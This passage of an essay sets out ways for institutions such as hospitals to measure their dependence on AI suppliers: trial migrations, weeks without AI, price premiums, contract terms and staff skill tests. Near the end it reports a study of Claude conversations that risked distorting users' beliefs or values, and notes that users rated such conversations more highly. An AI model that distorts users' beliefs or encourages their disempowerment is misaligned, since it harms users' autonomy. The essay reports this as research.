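| Performance without AI | Staff's unaided results now ÷ their unaided results before AI | Planned periods without AI |
| Price premium | Price per finished task ÷ price of the same task from the nearest acceptable substitute | Invoices, quotes and published prices |
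| Mutual importance | Buyer's share of the provider's revenue, set against the provider's share of the buyer's critical work | The provider's accounts and the buyer's list of critical tasks |
| Contract terms | Days of notice ÷ days a migration takes; share of expected spending at a fixed price; limits on use | The contract and the trial migration |
| Staff | Share of critical tasks that at least two employees can do or check unaided | Practical tests |
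| Work in the economy | Pay ÷ national income; taxes on pay ÷ all tax revenue | National statistics |

### Moving real work

Managers' estimates of how easily they could switch AI suppliers are a poor substitute for trying to switch. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports an early 2026 survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting other programs. The 542 respondents were American executives and other decision-makers at organisations that paid for AI. Of these, 89% believed they could change AI supplier within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate. Of those who had tried, 42% reported a smooth transition, while 58% said the move had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected. So only about 28% of all respondents had been through a smooth migration.

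This suggests overconfidence but doesn't measure it. A move can take far more work than planned and still finish within four weeks. The 58% also combines total failures with moves that were difficult but succeeded, and we don't know whether people who had struggled were less optimistic about the next attempt. Zapier has an interest in the result, because it advertises its product as a way to swap AI models without rebuilding everything around them.

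An institution can get a better figure by moving one task to another supplier for a month. It should first write down its estimates of the time and cost, and the quality the new supplier must reach. If the team expected the move to take four weeks and it took ten, its other estimates probably need a large correction too.

The trial will be misleadingly cheap if managers choose an easy task. A better choice is a task with many connections to other systems, like the tasks VMware's customers left until last.

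### Working without AI

A period without AI shows what an institution could still do if all its providers failed at once. The most useful result is how well staff work unaided compared with before AI. In the Polish clinics, doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a ratio of 0.79. The difference between days with AI and days without it is less useful, because it also grows when the AI improves. An institution with no records from before AI can use its first test as a baseline.

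Even a well-run test can understate or overstate dependence. Staff can get through a week by postponing difficult work or staying late every evening, but they couldn't do that for a year. They may also start slowly because they are out of practice, then speed up after a few days. Recording each day separately helps show whether staff are out of practice or nobody has the skill. A longer interruption, like Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, leaves less room for postponing work.

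The test also needs repeating, because reliance can grow with use. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who sometimes follows an AI adviser and sometimes acts independently. Let *r* be the share of decisions in which the person follows the advice. Each month, reliance spreads to a fraction *g* of the remaining decisions and fades from a fraction *d* of those it already covers:

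next month's *r* = (1 − *d*)*r* + *g*(1 − *r*).

Suppose *g* is 5% and *d* is 2%, and the person starts with no reliance. Then *r* is 5% after one month and 42% after a year, and it eventually settles at 71%. A hospital that tested its staff only in the first month would find almost no reliance. These rates are invented, and Oberman's paper is a mathematical argument without data on real users. But it defines a person's power as what the person could still secure whatever the adviser said, which is close to the idea of an outside option.

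### What a price premium shows

A customer who pays far more than a substitute would cost may be locked in or may be buying something better. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, at roughly six times the price of open ones.

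Open models scored about 90% as well as closed models on a difficult science test. In the first half of 2025, they took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model's score on it. Some customers paid more for a model that did worse on the benchmarks. GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens, while the open model Qwen 235B cost $0.18. Qwen scored higher in science and coding, but GPT-4.1 was far more popular. In most of Nagle and Yue's comparisons, open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores.

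They estimate that customers across the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better. This is a rough extrapolation, since OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. It also leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle considers a valid reason to stay with a closed model, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*

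Nagle and Yue could not separate switching costs from other explanations, such as trust in a familiar brand or reluctance to use a foreign model. Some evidence suggests that users are not locked in, at least on OpenRouter, where changing models takes little technical work. The investor Tunguz (2025) reports that most models there lost 60% to 70% of their users within a month.

Quality can also justify a large premium. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, gives 2026 results from a demanding test of AI agents, in which the closed model GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.4% of the time and the best open model 67.9%. The open model failed almost twice as often. Suppose the closed model costs 60 cents per task and the open one 10 cents, and a programmer's time to find and fix each failure costs $5:

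closed model: $0.60 + 0.166 × $5 = $1.43 per task

open model: $0.10 + 0.321 × $5 = $1.71 per task.

The closed model is cheaper overall, despite costing six times as much to run. This doesn't explain why people chose GPT-4.1 over a model that was better on the benchmarks, unless the benchmarks missed something those people cared about, such as reliability. I read the 2025 gap as a mixture of quality, trust and habit, and as weak evidence of lock-in.

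Customers' choices have changed a great deal since then. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's service, which is similar to OpenRouter, rose from under 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These models received only 14% of the spending because closed models cost about 7.8 times as much per token. On OpenRouter, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026).

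The average price per token on Vercel's service fell by 13.6% in July. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) attributes the whole fall to customers choosing cheaper models. Three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models that month, which suggests that they were free to switch. In August, the average price fell by 23.2% (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

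But customers didn't necessarily leave closed models. Total use grew by 59% in July while the open-weight share rose from 29% to 36%, so use of all other models grew by about 43%. Vercel thinks the cheapest models and Claude Opus do different kinds of work. Anthropic still received 65% of the spending, with tokens priced at 4.4 times the average for other developers, although customers could switch by changing one line of code. These figures use list prices, so they miss any discounts. Lambert (2026) warns in *How big is the open model economy today?* that all measures of open-model adoption are very imprecise.

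The size of the premium also depends on what the buyer compares. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) shows that Claude Fable 5 cost 3.3 times as much per token as the Chinese model Kimi K3, but only 2.3 times as much to complete the same set of tests, because Kimi K3 needed more tokens. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast. The choice of substitute can matter even more. According to Tunguz (2026), the typical leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2 in July 2026, and the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. GPT-5.2 therefore cost about 1.2 times as much as the typical model and about 10 times as much as the cheapest.

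An institution should therefore calculate its own premium by comparing prices per finished task, and only against substitutes that have passed a trial on its own work. If the premium rises over several years while the difference in quality stays the same, lock-in becomes a more likely explanation.

### Which side would lose more

A buyer can compare the share of the provider's revenue that it supplies with the share of its critical work that depends on the provider. A hospital might define critical work as anything it couldn't stop for a day without harming patients or losing a lot of money. It would then count how much of that work runs on the provider's models, including those inside other companies' software, and has no tested replacement.

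For nearly all buyers, the two shares are very unequal. A customer paying $10 million a year supplies about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas 27% of the executives in Flanigan's survey said they relied on AI suppliers for most or all of their operations. But a buyer's share of revenue can understate its power, since the Pentagon was a small customer that could still do Anthropic serious harm, and small customers can bargain together. The provider's share of critical work can overstate a buyer's dependence, because a hospital may use one model for everything and be able to replace it in a day.

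Contract terms affect how far the provider can exploit this imbalance. The notice period is a useful measure only when divided by the time a migration takes. If a hospital gets 90 days' notice and needs 210 days to move, the ratio is 0.43, and some departments will lose the service before its replacement is ready.

For price, the buyer can calculate what share of its expected spending has a fixed price or a firm upper limit. A percentage discount like the one federal agencies get on ChatGPT doesn't count as a fixed price. For use, the buyer should list the provider's rights to forbid a task, change the model or withdraw it, and its own rights to keep its records, instructions and tests.

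Repeating this exercise at every renewal helps the buyer track which rights it has given up. HMRC, for example, gave up its right to take work elsewhere in return for savings. Even good terms can fail to protect the buyer. A long notice period does not help if a government orders an immediate shutdown, as happened in June 2026. In Flanigan's survey, 29% said they negotiated shorter or more flexible contracts, but a short contract also lets the provider raise its price sooner.

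### Staff who can find the mistakes

Staff can lose the ability to do or check the AI's work while keeping their job titles, so the loss doesn't appear on an organisation chart. A hospital can test for it by planting 20 errors in a set of old discharge letters and asking staff to find them. If they find 15, the detection rate is 75%. The hospital should also ask some of them to write letters without AI, since spotting an error and writing a whole letter are different skills.

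The hospital can then count the critical tasks that at least two people can do or check to an acceptable standard. The minimum is two because one person may be ill or leave. This count can reveal a shortage before the hospital tries to leave a supplier, whereas HMRC discovered its shortage while leaving one.

People look harder when they know somebody has planted errors, so such a test probably overstates how many they catch on an ordinary day. Mixing the altered letters into routine training would give a more realistic result. The hospital should also report results for new and experienced staff separately, because a good average could come entirely from people who learned the work before AI and will retire within a few years.

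### How a hospital could estimate its outside option

The hospital group discussed earlier values its AI service for notes and billing at $10 million a year. Suppose it pays $3 million for the service and wants to know how much more it should be willing to pay at renewal.

In March, the hospital turns the AI off for a week, except where a delay could endanger a patient. Overtime and temporary staff cost $100,000, billing mistakes cost $40,000, and cancelled appointments cost $20,000. These figures include clearing any work that staff put off until the following week. If a year has 50 normal weeks, working without AI would cost 50 × $160,000 = $8 million a year. The hospital would be left with a value of $10 million − $8 million = $2 million.

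In September, it moves one of its 20 departments to a second provider. The move takes six weeks and costs $150,000, so moving all 20 would cost about $3 million, or $1 million a year over a three-year contract. Doctors have to correct the new model's notes slightly more often, which reduces the value of the service from $10 million to $9.5 million. The second provider would charge $4 million a year.

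| $ million a year | Work without AI | Move to the second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | 2 | 9.5 |
| Price of the service | 0 | 4 |
| Cost of moving | 0 | 1 |
| What the hospital keeps | 2 | 4.5 |

The outside option is the better of the two, worth $4.5 million. The hospital should therefore leave if its present provider asks for more than $5.5 million ($10 million − $4.5 million). Without the trial migration, it might have thought it had to accept anything up to $8 million. The two tests cost $310,000 in total, about a tenth of its annual bill.

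The estimate is more sensitive to some errors than to others. If the full migration cost twice as much as expected, the outside option would fall to $3.5 million and the highest acceptable price would rise to $6.5 million. But if a week without AI cost only $120,000, working without AI would be worth $4 million, which is still less than switching, so the highest acceptable price wouldn't change. The value of working without AI matters only if every provider becomes unavailable.

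The trial also shows how much notice the hospital needs. With four teams, each moving one department every six weeks, the full migration would take 30 weeks. If the hospital had only 90 days' notice, it would have moved eight departments by the time the service ended, and the other 12 would have to work without AI until they were moved.

Suppose the next AI-free week costs $180,000 instead of $160,000. If unaided staff write as many notes per hour as they did a year earlier, with as few mistakes, the AI has probably improved. The service is then worth about $11 million, and working without it is still worth $2 million. If staff have become slower, the service is still worth $10 million, but working without it is worth only $1 million. A hospital that recorded only the cost of the week couldn't tell these two situations apart.

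### Work's share of income and taxes

The US labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest reading. As discussed in the previous section, the share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI and is an imperfect measure of workers' power.

The share of tax revenue that comes from work measures how much a government depends on its people's jobs. It equals income tax on pay plus payroll taxes, divided by all tax revenue. In recent years, payroll taxes have supplied about a third of US federal revenue, and individual income tax about half. Income tax also covers investment income, but if we assume three-quarters of it comes from pay, work supplies roughly 70% of the total.

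This figure leaves out sales taxes, which people often pay from their wages, so it understates some governments' dependence on work. It can also cause false alarm, since a Gulf state that doesn't tax wages would score close to zero even though its economy would stop without foreign workers. Changes over time within one country are more informative than comparisons between countries, if tax rates haven't changed.

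### Early warnings and late confirmation

The most useful early warnings are that staff perform worse without the AI, trial migrations become more expensive, the number of trainees falls, and the hospital gives up contract rights at renewal. All of these can happen while the price is still low. A rise in the provider's share of critical work is also an early warning if the hospital has no tested replacement.

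The price premium usually appears after the buyer has lost bargaining power, because the provider can raise its price only once the buyer's alternatives have got worse. A failed attempt to leave is even later evidence. The buyer's share of the provider's revenue rarely gives any warning, since for most buyers it was tiny from the start. The labour share and the tax share also lag, because employers can stop hiring juniors several years before total pay falls.

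High usage does not show whether a buyer has lost bargaining power. Two hospitals that use AI for every discharge letter would have identical usage figures even if one had a second provider ready to take over and the other had no alternative. Satisfaction doesn't show it either, because staff can like a service whether or not the hospital could replace it.

A study of conversations with Claude gives another reason not to rely on satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Anthropic researchers and their academic collaborators, analysed 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer service. It looked for ones that could lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. For example, some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its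 messages unchanged. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

We can learn little about institutions from these results. Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations, which contain no information about contracts, prices or alternative suppliers. They also count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS would not count. A hospital's doctors could therefore have healthy conversations with Claude while the hospital lost every practical way of replacing it.

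In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher proportion of positive ratings than the average conversation. People may like an assistant partly because it lets them stop deciding for themselves, so a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can still manage without AI has to observe them working without it, rather than rely on how satisfied they are with it.
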